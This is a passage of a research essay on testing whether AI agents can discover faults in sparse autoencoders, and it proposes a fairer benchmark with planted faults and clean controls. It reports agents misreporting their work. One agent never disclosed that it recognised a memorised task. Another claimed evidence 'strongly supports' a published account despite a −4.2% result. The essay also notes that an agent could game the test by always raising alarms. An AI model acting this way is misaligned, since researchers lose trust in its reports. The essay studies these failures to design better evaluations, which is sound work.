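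In all this work, someone has already stated the claim or rule to test. Several SAE faults went unnoticed because they broke assumptions that nobody had written down, such as that a "starts with S" latent will fire on "short". *Can Language Models Falsify?* notes that many scientific hypotheses are hard to put in a form that code can check. A person could ask an agent to list the assumptions behind an SAE result and try to disprove each one, but these studies don't test whether agents would list the right ones.

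### Why rediscovering absorption would prove little

If an agent were given the Gemma Scope SAEs and discovered absorption, the result would be hard to interpret if its model was trained on text from after September 2024. That text probably included the absorption paper, later discussions of it and perhaps the code for the metric, so an agent that chose the first-letter task might just be reproducing what had worked before.

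In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found this problem in another area of interpretability. They had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 try to identify what individual components of language models do, then compared its answers with six published analyses. One of these analyses explains how GPT-2 predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

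When the team asked Claude about that analysis directly, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. During the test, it never said that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and it made mistakes despite knowing the answer. An agent can therefore appear to be discovering a result that it has already seen.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly rearranged ones. Accuracy barely changed until the rearranged results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Its good performance at lower noise levels could have come from remembering the answer or from detecting the pattern despite the noise.

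Memory can also lead an agent to a false conclusion. Bai and colleagues audited an agent's attempt to replicate the same GPT-2 analysis. The agent identified components that preserved −4.2% of the model's performance on the task, but reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the published account. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the expected conclusion.

Even a model that hasn't memorised a result may guess it. Haklay and colleagues point out that researchers have studied only a few such tasks in depth, so there are few plausible answers. The instructions can also make the task too easy by telling the agent that an SAE contains a fault. The agent then doesn't have to doubt a reassuring explanation, and the need to do so delayed several of the six discoveries.

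Earlier researchers had described one component of a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments cast doubt on this label because they did not consistently show that behavior, but it was people who decided to follow up the discrepancy. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

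### A fairer test

A fair test would use faults that the model can't have read about. *SAEScientist-Bench* and the study by Kirgis and colleagues each supply part of the design, but neither planted faults in SAEs for agents to find.

Researchers could plant faults in SAEs trained on artificial data, where they know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* has already used such data to expose a new problem in the Matching Pursuit SAE, which can improve its reconstructions by exploiting interference between overlapping features without learning the features.

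Researchers could also alter an SAE trained on a language model. For example, they could make one latent stop firing after the hundredth token of a passage and have a copy fire from then on. The usual scores, reconstruction and L0, would stay the same, so to find the change an agent would have to compare early and late tokens, or notice that two latents have the same direction but never fire together. The agent should be able to use the SAE only through an interface, so that it can't find the change by reading the code.

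Planted faults are limited to what their designers can imagine, so the test also needs real ones. A team that has found an artifact but not yet published it could share the SAEs and later grade the agents' reports, as was done for Kirgis and colleagues. Few such artifacts will be available at any time, so this part of the test would be small.

Some of the SAEs should contain no planted fault, and agents shouldn't know how many do. Otherwise an agent could do well by raising an alarm every time. The detector in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* caught 67% of post-hoc selection when it had logs and code, but it also flagged 27% of clean cases. If one SAE in ten had a fault, an equally accurate agent would raise about seven correct alarms and 24 false ones for every 100 SAEs. In SAEs trained on language models, graders would also have to check whether an unexpected alarm came from a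 real fault that nobody planted.

Human teams should get the same SAEs, computing power, deadline and number of submissions as the agents, and should be free to revise their ideas. The study should compare results at equal cost as well as at equal computing power. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an agent's use of its language model cost about $4 an hour, so the price of one human hour would buy about 38 agent hours, before the cost of running experiments. A third group, in which people direct agents, would show whether people and agents find more flaws together than separately.

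Graders should score the four stages of discovery separately, since an agent might record an odd result and then misread it, as Claude Opus 5 did with its Portuguese latent. Before each experiment, agents should also write down their hypothesis and the result that would refute it. Chen and colleagues similarly locked each agent's description of its method before any results arrived.

Finally, graders could borrow the noise test from Haklay and colleagues and give some agents rearranged experimental results. If an agent still reports the same fault, its conclusion didn't come from the evidence.
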